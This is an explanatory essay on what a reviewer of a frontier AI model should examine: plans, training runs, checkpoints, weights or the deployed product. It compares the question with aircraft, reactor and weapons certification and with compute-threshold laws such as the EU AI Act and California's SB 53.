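# What counts as the design under review for a frontier AI model

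## How a frontier model is built and what parts it has

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can draft a contract, write software and operate a computer for hours, and some of these abilities are dangerous if misused. Companies therefore test their models before release, and some also give access to outside reviewers, including government testing centres that work under voluntary arrangements. An aviation authority examines a design, which is a described configuration that each aircraft of the type must conform to. AI has no settled counterpart, so it is unclear whether a company that says a model is ready should hand over the plan, the records of training, a file, a login, or access to its offices and staff.

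The company produces these things one after another as it builds the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) outlines the sequence, in which developers source data, pre-train a model, post-train it and integrate it into a system. The fullest public account of the earlier steps is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, which documents six open models. The largest, the "flagship", competes with other open models and is probably some way behind the best closed ones, but it went through the same broad stages. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about the later steps, in which a company turns a model into a service.

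### The plan for data and compute

Developers first decide how large the network will be, what data it will learn from and how much computation ("compute") training may use. At this point the model consists of documents, configuration files and the results of small trial runs.

The trial runs matter because nobody can afford to repeat the full-sized run several times. The K2 Team had planned to train its flagship with a batch of about 67 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, close to what the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used. It then trained much smaller models at three sizes, first with the batch scaled down to match and again with roughly half that. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On held-out text the gain was at most 1.1 per cent, and at one size the result was very slightly worse. The team halved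 the batch planned for the flagship. Much of any training plan rests on similar judgements, extrapolated from models hundreds of times smaller.

Researchers can rewrite a training plan quickly, and they can still change it after the run starts. For example, the K2 Team trained its flagship model on 7.05 trillion tokens, changed the data mix, and then trained it on another 8.05 trillion.

Outsiders usually see little of this, so a reviewer who wants the plan will have to ask for it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases of open models against 24 disclosure criteria for pre-training. They found the training stages named in all 41, but only two releases met the criterion for the compute used in the final training run. Developers of closed models publish summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* has boxes ticked for more than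 a million hours of audio and more than a million hours of video. Developers also publish a system card, a document that reports how they tested the model, with most major releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training summary in Anthropic's card of November 2026 and the earlier ones.

### Pre-training and its checkpoints

Pre-training is the first, large training run, which builds general abilities from a large body of data. The model predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Weights are numbers that set the strength of connections in the network, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Once training has fixed them, they determine how the model turns input into output. The K2 flagship has about 379 billion parameters,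 nearly all of them weights, and its pre-training took 450,000 steps.

A training run is a process on a cluster of processors that leaves behind logs and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, deleted most of them as storage filled up, and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. Checkpoints made for resuming a run also contain the state of the training algorithm, which is the running tallies that help determine the next adjustment to the weights. *SwaFlow* (2026), a release of experimental language models, includes 386 of these full checkpoints. Anyone can test one of them or load it and continue training, even on different data.

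Engineers can stop a training run at any time and restart it from a checkpoint, and some restarts are automatic. In the K2 setup, a monitor checked the recent training loss every 30 minutes. If the loss was too high for ten steps in a row, the monitor returned the run to the last checkpoint before the problem. Many of the flagship's loss spikes (69 per cent in the first phase, 35 per cent in the second) were on branches of training that the team abandoned. A complete log therefore includes training that did not contribute to the finished model. The K2 Team also distinguishes routine restarts from "interventions", which it defines as deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. A reviewer reading the log would want the same distinction.

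Pre-training does not always end with one obvious model either. The K2 Team averaged four late checkpoints, spaced 1,500 steps apart, and continued from the average, a set of weights that no training step had produced. The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including newly added records of AI agents at work. This stage increased the length of text the model could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

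Many developers call this middle stage mid-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition. If post-training means all training after the first large run, it includes mid-training. The naming matters because a company can truthfully announce that pre-training is complete while a lot of general learning is still to come.

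### Post-training and the chosen weights

Post-training, in that broad sense, includes fine-tuning, where the model learns from a smaller and more targeted set of examples, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. The K2 Team started from a single checkpoint and used reinforcement learning to train five "experts". Four specialized in search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and the fifth in both following instructions and abstaining when it lacks an answer. Merging the five sets of weights into one took a few minutes. The team then tested the merged model, found weaknesses, such as handling unfamiliar agent software, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations that targeted them. All of this took 13.3 days of training time.

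That is a short time for so much change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone. A review of the K2 flagship two weeks before it was finished would have missed all five experts.

The developer then chooses which weights to release. The K2 flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can train the model further in days or less. Only the developer's own staff can do this with a closed model. Publishing the weights lets anyone with the hardware do it, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

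The phrase "the final weights" can be ambiguous because a model may have several released versions. *K2-Horizon* also includes compressed builds, which store the numbers at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Two of the smaller K2 models tended to fall into repetitive loops, so the team briefly trained them further. The published scores for these models on two benchmarks come from the later checkpoints. Closed development involves even more variants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Its results are for the final snapshots unless otherwise stated. External evaluators tested different iterations, some with training against harmful behaviour and some without.

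### From weights to a deployed product

A file of weights does nothing until software loads it onto processors and passes it input. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the layout of the network), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. They proposed these definitions after reviewing academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, where they found the boundary between model and system ambiguous and definitions of "model" especially sparse. Users interact with a system. From here on, "the deployed product" means the weights together with a system prompt, safeguards, a scaffold and serving software.

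The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's input. It is text, so the operator can edit it in minutes without changing the weights. It still affects the model's behaviour. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

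**Safeguards.** Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use. Trained refusals sit in the weights, so changing them usually means more training. Input and output filters and account checks run outside the weights, and the company can adjust them while the product is live. Trained refusals can also depend on information about the account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can then send the same request to the same weights and get different answers. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) without the safeguards outside the weights, to learn how the model itself behaves. These tests are sensible, but they don't measure the system ordinary users get, which includes those safeguards.

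**Scaffold.** The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It is ordinary code, and customers who build on a company's model write their own, so the developer may never see most of the scaffolds in use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that testing a model through a direct connection mischaracterises its safety if it will work as an agent. One reason is that a scaffold may split a task into many smaller calls to the model, and the safety instructions may not reach the calls that do the work. The paper recommends that auditors measure what share of the safety instructions reaches those calls.

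**Serving software** runs the weights on machines and answers requests. Customers can reach Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists two Google Cloud versions, one that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. A fast mode runs up to 2.5 times faster. Serving choices can also make one model look like two. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open release, "thinking" before an answer is a setting that the user turns on with each request, but some providers offer it as a separate endpoint.

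Developers keep updating models and their documentation after launch. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had revised it on three dates by the end of the month. The revisions corrected some health results and added appendices on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a new agent product. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may reflect later versions than the ones it launched, so a model's name does not identify a single version. Anthropic revised the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after release to reduce false alarms.

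### One run, several models; one product, several models

A training run can produce more than one model, and a model does not necessarily become exactly one product. *SwaFlow* includes raw and averaged versions of its final model, and an instruction-tuned version of each. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model and a reasoning model from one pipeline, with checkpoints from every major stage in between.

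Two products can differ without any additional training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A test of what the weights can do therefore applies to both products, but a test of the safeguards applies only to the product tested.

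When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 flag a query about cybersecurity, most Claude applications pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged biology queries go to Claude Opus 5. Developers who connect through Anthropic's programming interface have to configure this fallback themselves. When the first Fable launched in June, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A reviewer who probes for dangerous biology would trigger them far more often, and could end up assessing Opus 5 but reporting the results as Fable 5.2's.

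### What the company could hand over

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part, such as one component tested in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or its users change. Their own preference is to audit the company as well as its models. The candidates, with what a reviewer would receive in each case, are:

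- **The training plan:** documents, configuration files and the results of trial runs.
- **The compute run:** logs of the training process, including restarts and interventions, and records of the computation used.
- **A checkpoint:** the weights as they stood at one point in training, perhaps with the state needed to resume.
- **The final weights:** the files that the developer chose to release or serve, in a stated build.
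- **The deployed product:** access to the running service, with its prompt, safeguards, scaffold and serving software in place.
- **The developer:** internal records, security arrangements, procedures and interviews with staff.

The choice among them decides what the reviewer tests and which later change makes the result out of date.

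## What "design" means in aircraft, nuclear and weapons reviews

Some older fields have written rules that specify what an applicant must submit for review. People who want frontier models to require government approval often borrow from these fields. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as models for a regime that would require approval for training, releasing weights and providing API access. The FAA and the NRC approve something more specific than any of these, and much of the analogy depends on exactly what they approve.

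### The aircraft type design

In US aviation law the reviewed object is the "type design". Its definition (14 CFR 21.31) is in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*; the eCFR is the government's running online text of federal regulations. Nearly every type design consists of:

- the drawings and specifications that define the configuration of the product, with a list of them
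- the information on dimensions, materials and processes that defines its structural strength
- the airworthiness limitations, which form a section of the maintenance instructions
- any other data that someone would need in order to judge later products of the same type by comparison.

The last item is needed because the FAA examines one design, a factory builds hundreds of aircraft from it, and someone has to be able to compare each aircraft with the original. Manufacturing processes are on the list for a related reason, which is that following the same process gives the same part each time. The British version, *21.A.31 Type design* from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), links information on materials, processes and methods of assembly to making sure that the product conforms. Training a model is different, since two runs of the same plan will usually end with different weights.

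An applicant for a type certificate submits the type design together with test reports and computations. The FAA then has to find that both the design on paper and the physical product meet the requirements. The certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations that the FAA checked compliance against, and any other conditions. In effect, the FAA approves a described aircraft only for use within stated limits.

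### The "essentially complete" reactor

A reactor vendor can ask the NRC to certify a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. Under the eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information* (10 CFR 52.47), the vendor must supply an "essentially complete" design, except for site-specific elements such as the water intake and the ultimate heat sink, where the plant finally sheds its heat. The application must include enough detail for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about the design before granting certification. The design is final in the sense that the NRC's decision is meant to be settled, though the drawings may still change.

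The central document is the final safety analysis report, which is written before the plant exists. It describes the plant, the basis for its design and the limits on its operation, and analyses how the plant would behave when things go wrong. In one required calculation, the vendor assumes that fission products escape from the core into the containment while the reactor runs at its ultimate power level. The vendor then works out the dose to a person at the boundary of the exclusion area, using the expected leak rate of the containment and the assumed weather at the site. That dose may not exceed 25 rem in any two-hour period after the release begins.

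A vendor may also seek certification for only part of a plant. It must then supply a representative concept for the rest, along with interface requirements, which are the conditions that the uncertified parts have to meet. It must also show that inspection, test or analysis can verify those conditions. AI developers whose customers write their own scaffolds are in a similar position. They could in principle state what a scaffold has to do for a review's findings to hold, and the measure proposed in *Safety Under Scaffolding* would be a natural candidate for such a condition.

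### Configuration baselines in weapons programmes

The US Defense Department buys the weapons it reviews, so its definition of a design comes from contract management as much as from safety law. A configuration baseline is the agreed description of a system at a given point in a programme, and it serves as the reference for later changes. A programme normally has three: the functional baseline describes what the system must do, the allocated baseline divides those requirements among the system's parts, and the product baseline is the detailed design that the contractor builds to. A weapon can therefore have an approved baseline before engineers have designed most of its components. This is closer to the AI case than a type certificate is, because an AI company also has different things to show at different stages.

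A baseline is most useful when it stays unchanged long enough to test. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warned that rapid configuration changes, among other factors, make it hard to generalise from particular tests to engineering or purchasing decisions. One of its remedies is to involve testers early in development and keep evaluating the model as it changes.

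### The three tests

These objects look quite different, but each lets a reviewer predict how the product will behave, confirm that what is in use matches what the reviewer examined, and detect later changes. From here on, "the three tests" are whether an object lets a reviewer do each of these things.

The dose calculation for a reactor and the computations in an application for a type certificate are both predictions made from documents. They let a reviewer reject a bad design before anyone builds it, and they cover conditions that would be too dangerous to create on purpose.

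Before the FAA tests an aircraft, the applicant must check that its materials, parts and assembly conform to the type design, and sign a statement of conformity for what it presents. Nobody may change the aircraft between that check and the test unless the FAA authorises it. For every aircraft built afterwards, an airworthiness approval certifies that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A reactor vendor's application must propose inspections, tests and analyses, with acceptance criteria, that would together give reasonable assurance that the finished plant conforms to the certified design. AI companies have no comparable routine, which is how the external evaluators of Mythos 5.1 could end up testing different iterations of it.

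**Detecting changes.** A regulator relies on the approval holder to compare proposed changes with the approved description and keep records, and rarely finds a change by looking at the product. As a backstop in aviation, the certificate holder must report certain failures and defects, such as fires, brake failures and structural failures, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. Some of these will turn out to come from a change that someone misjudged.

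### How regulators sort changes

A type certificate normally stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. Some types remain in production for decades, and their designs are expected to change over that time. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* and the related rule on new certificates (14 CFR 21.19), the FAA sorts changes roughly as follows.

| Change | What puts a change in this group | What follows |
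|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness | The FAA can accept a method of approval that doesn't require the applicant to send it the data first |
| Major | Any other change to the type design | The applicant supplies data, shows that the change and the areas it affects comply, and certifies this |
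| Significant | The general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions behind certification no longer hold, or the FAA finds the change significant for other reasons | The changed and affected areas must generally meet current rules instead of older ones |
| New type | A change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation | The applicant needs a new type certificate |

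Whether a design change is "significant" determines which edition of the rules applies. The separate distinction between minor and major changes determines how the FAA approves the change. To decide whether a change is significant, the FAA has to consider it together with all previous relevant design changes. Otherwise a company could arrive at a very different aircraft through a long series of small changes, each of which looked harmless compared with the previous version. An AI developer that updates a model every few weeks could end up with a very different model in the same way, without intending to.

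Approval of a major change to an engine also covers only the configuration that the applicant changed, unless the applicant names other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with them. Under a similar rule for AI, a review of the full-precision weights wouldn't automatically cover a compressed build.

Reactor operators have more freedom to act first. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), a licensee may change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment if the change leaves the technical specifications in the licence alone and meets none of eight criteria. Four of these concern increases. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would cause a more than minimal rise in:

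- the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report has already evaluated
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

Two more criteria apply when a change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from any already evaluated. Another applies when a change would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in fission products. The last applies when the operator departs from the evaluation method in the safety analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose. A change in how the operator calculates risk can therefore require review even if the plant itself stays the same.

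The definition of a change covers hardware and procedures, and the procedures include the operator actions and response times that the analysis assumes. When a licensee makes a change without an amendment, it must record why the change didn't need one. It must also send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months and keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. Under Part 53, a separate set of reactor rules, licensees also screen changes to their programmes and organisations (eCFR, *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval*).

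Approved reactor designs change during construction too. The NRC amended the licences for the two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, many times while they were under construction.

Most of the eight criteria refer to something the safety analysis has already evaluated. A licensee can ask whether a new pump makes a known accident more frequent, because it already has a list of accidents with an estimated frequency for each. Frontier developers have lists of dangerous capabilities and test for them, but I expect few could say how often a given failure occurs in use. A threshold such as "more than a minimal increase" has little meaning without that figure.

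### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how change control can fail even when all the categories exist. The aircraft was derived from a type the FAA first certified in the 1960s, so Boeing needed an amended certificate rather than a new one. Larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the MAX handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

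In the early safety assessment, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later decided that it also needed MCAS at low speeds, where a given stabiliser movement has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly.

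The change came before the FAA certified the aircraft, and the FAA flew the correct version. The rule against changes between the conformity check and the test keeps the aircraft matched to its drawings, but it doesn't ensure that an earlier safety assessment matches either of them. Some people at the FAA had detected the change, but others whose judgement depended on the old figure did not hear about it.

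A reviewer could guard against this by recording which design features each analysis relies on and reopening the analysis when any of them changes. The reviewer would need to do the same for assumptions. Boeing's assessment relied partly on an assumption about how quickly pilots would recognise and counter a malfunction, and a function with four times the authority leaves them less room for error. AI companies face a version of this problem whenever they test one snapshot of a model, train it further and reuse the earlier result in the release documents. That result may well still be right, but someone has to check that it holds for the released model.

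### When software changes a weapon

The Defense Department already reviews systems whose behaviour can change through machine learning. Its main policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls under an exemption, such as the one for certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

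A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the original's, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. This standard isn't specific to machine learning. If a contractor retrains the network that recognises targets in a fielded weapon, whether the weapon goes back to the senior officials depends on how different the result is, and the directive's glossary doesn't define "substantially". The answer will depend largely on how precisely the officials recorded what they approved the first time.

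Testing has a lower threshold. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires any change after initial operational testing to undergo appropriate verification and testing, as the department's director of operational testing directs, to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers look for new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status, and examine how the weapon behaves in each. If the change alters how the weapon can move between states, the director may require a new operational test of the whole system.

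That approach suits software with a modest number of distinct modes better than it suits a neural network. Retraining a network could leave a weapon's modes, such as searching, tracking and engaging, unchanged but cause it to mistake a different set of vehicles for targets. The general duty to test any change would cover that case, but checking for new states might not reveal it.

The directive also treats the ability to modify a weapon as a safety feature. Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its operating environment, its data inputs and how people use it. Such changes can mean a weapon needs more testing even if nobody has modified it. The same reasoning applies well to AI models, whose users keep finding new uses for them.

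The directive covers only part of frontier AI. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. A separate Department of Defense manual covers testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly, including those with neural networks and adaptive algorithms.

The 2023 directive was still the basis for reviews in mid-2026. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would add testing criteria and a repository for failures and near misses. It would also give more work to the operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had just asked to cut by two-thirds.

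### How far the comparison carries over to weights

Matching is easier for weights than for aircraft. No two aircraft are identical, so inspectors check whether each part falls within its tolerances. Weights are a file, and anyone with two copies can check whether they are identical, usually by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file's contents. This check doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters, and it wouldn't reveal that the service had passed a flagged question to an older model. An outside reviewer would also need a way to know which file the company's servers were running.

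A hash shows that a file has changed, but not how much the change matters. Compressing a model and training it for another month with reinforcement learning both produce a new hash. The FAA can have a category of minor changes because engineers can usually estimate how a modification will affect weight, balance and strength before anyone flies the aircraft. An AI developer can make rough guesses about the effects of further training, but mostly it has to train the model and then test it again.

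The analogy between a model's weights and engineering drawings is weakest on prediction. The weights describe the product more exactly than any set of drawings, but they are much less useful for predicting its behaviour. An engineer can calculate from drawings and material data roughly what load a wing will bear. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights whether it will help with a cyberattack if the request takes an unusual form, because researchers can so far interpret only part of what happens inside a large network.

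Aircraft review also relies on testing, so this difference might seem overstated. The FAA requires most aircraft types to fly for at least 150 hours to show that they are reliable, or 300 if they use a turbine engine of a type new to certified aircraft. The NRC's rules also provide for "prototype plants", which are used to test new safety features. If regulators accept tests where calculation isn't enough, they could accept them for AI.

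Tests serve different purposes for aircraft and language models. Before flight tests begin, an aircraft maker has to show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, finish the ground tests and confirm that the aircraft conforms to its design. The flights then check the engineers' predictions, and a surprising result means that the engineers have misunderstood something. Physical behaviour also tends to vary smoothly, so engineers can use a test at one weight and speed to predict behaviour at similar ones. A language model, however, can refuse a request and then answer it fully when it is reworded, and evaluators often have no theory for predicting how far a result extends.

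The contrast is less sharp for aircraft software, and MCAS showed that calculation can go wrong when it depends on how people react. Even so, aviation regulators have another advantage, because operating limitations restrict the conditions in which an aircraft may fly, and testers need to cover only those. A general-purpose model has terms of use, but they permit almost anything a person can type. A reviewer who can't predict behaviour from the weights would have to test very widely, or approve the model for a narrower set of uses.

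Mark and Scher accept that language models serve different purposes from aircraft, and that an approval scheme for AI would need to be more flexible and agile than earlier ones. They borrow the idea of built-in accident prevention from the NRC, but their examples for AI, air-gapping and protection against exfiltration, are properties of the place where the weights are kept rather than of a design. They would also have developers make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, for a model's release before development starts. A developer asking for permission to train a model has only a plan, whereas one asking for permission to release it has a file that reviewers can test and later match.

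## The training plan and the compute run

A training plan sets out the data, method and computation a developer intends to use. A thorough plan also includes the tests to run during training. A compute run is the computation that follows, together with its logs and checkpoints. The run can differ a lot from the plan, as it did for the K2 flagship.

Most laws that deal with training use only one number from the training plan or the compute run, which is the total computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

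### How to count a training run

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A company that plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens should expect to use 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

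The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average share of that speed they achieve. If the company has 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the same training would take about 52 days. The first formula needs details that only the developer has. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a data centre holds, and how long they ran, can use the second formula to check whether the developer's figure is plausible.

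### Laws that apply before training ends

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under Article 52, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission's guidelines say it expects them to estimate the training compute before the large pre-training run. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

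The 500-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 FLOP on about the sixth day of training. Its developer would know this from the plan, so the two-week period would start when the developer made the estimate, possibly before training began.

The notification itself contains little detail. It should give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. The provider must believe, in its best judgement, that the estimate is within 30 per cent of the true figure, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith and actually use slightly more than 10^25. The Commission asks for much more from a provider that wants an exemption. That provider should supply achieved or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the data and the training techniques as well. The Commission may therefore learn most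 about the plans of companies that think their models shouldn't be covered. Planned safeguards are not a ground for exemption.

The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports on "ongoing or planned activities" related to training the most capable models. The reports would also cover the security of the training process, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The interim threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, which would have let officials compare declared training runs with declared hardware.

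In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports covering the next six months, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Under his own order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, officials instead identify "covered frontier models" through a classified benchmarking process, and the National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Participation is voluntary. A benchmark measures abilities more directly than a count of operations does, but it needs a model that already runs. Officials could test a model still in development, but not one that exists only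 as a plan.

California came closest to regulating the period before training. Its bill SB 1047 was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million. Before initial training began, the developer would have had to:

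- protect the model against theft and misuse
- build the ability to shut down promptly both the training and every copy under its control
- write a safety and security protocol, with a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown.

The state's attorney general could have asked for the full protocol, but nobody had to approve it before training started. The bill's list of duties before training doesn't mention the data or the architecture. Under the bill, the state would have received a document about the developer's precautions, which are only one part of a training plan.

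### When post-training crosses the threshold

The following year California passed a narrower law, *Senate Bill 53* (2025). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer.

Suppose the company pre-trains its 500-billion-parameter model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model crosses the law's 10^26 threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning. It would not have been a frontier model under the law if the company had released it straight after pre-training, but it is one after post-training, so the company must publish a transparency report before or at release.

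A company can become a "frontier developer" under SB 53 before it has used enough computation to meet the law's threshold, if it has started training and "intends to use" that much. It would seem to qualify from the start of pre-training if it planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning, but not if it decided on the extra training later. The training plan would be good evidence of when the company decided, although SB 53 doesn't require the company to file it with anyone.

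### Objections to compute triggers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute is a poor way to decide which models a law covers, and they would rather have the law cover large developers. They accept that laws often rely on proxies but argue that compute is becoming a worse one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to reason at length before answering. Although o1-mini was much smaller than o1, it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, and they note disagreement about whether it would have covered o1.

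The o1 models also do better on many tasks when they have more time to think. Counts of training operations exclude inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order counts it. Ansari argues that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the real figure presumably varies a lot between tasks.

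Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts toward a threshold. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, and generating that data with other models takes computation too. Some runs fail and restart from earlier checkpoints, and some experimental techniques add nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that lawmakers can settle how to count each of these, but in many different ways, so one model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose the counting method that keeps them under the threshold.

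The Commission published its guidelines eleven days after their paper, and they settle many of these points for the EU:

| Computation spent on | Does it count towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training each set of weights that the developer later merges | Yes |
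| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach another model (distillation) | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | No |

Under these rules, the K2 Team would have to count the training compute of all five experts it merged. The distillation rule leaves the biggest gap, because a company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, use that model to generate training data for a small one, and count only the compute used to generate the data and train the small model.

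The guidelines don't mention restarts by name. Their general rule is to count whatever contributed to the model's abilities, which seems to leave out an abandoned branch. But they also include any computation that updates the model's parameters, so a stricter reading could count the abandoned steps. SB 53 has no comparable list.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if a covered model discovers a far more efficient architecture, the next model might be stronger and still fall below the threshold. They add that if companies keep spending more on training, a fixed threshold will eventually cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier, and regulators will waste time on them.

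### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a rough proxy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk, but supports using it because people can measure it, verify it and estimate it before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. By then someone may have stolen it. A high threshold also affects only a handful of companies, all of which can afford the paperwork.

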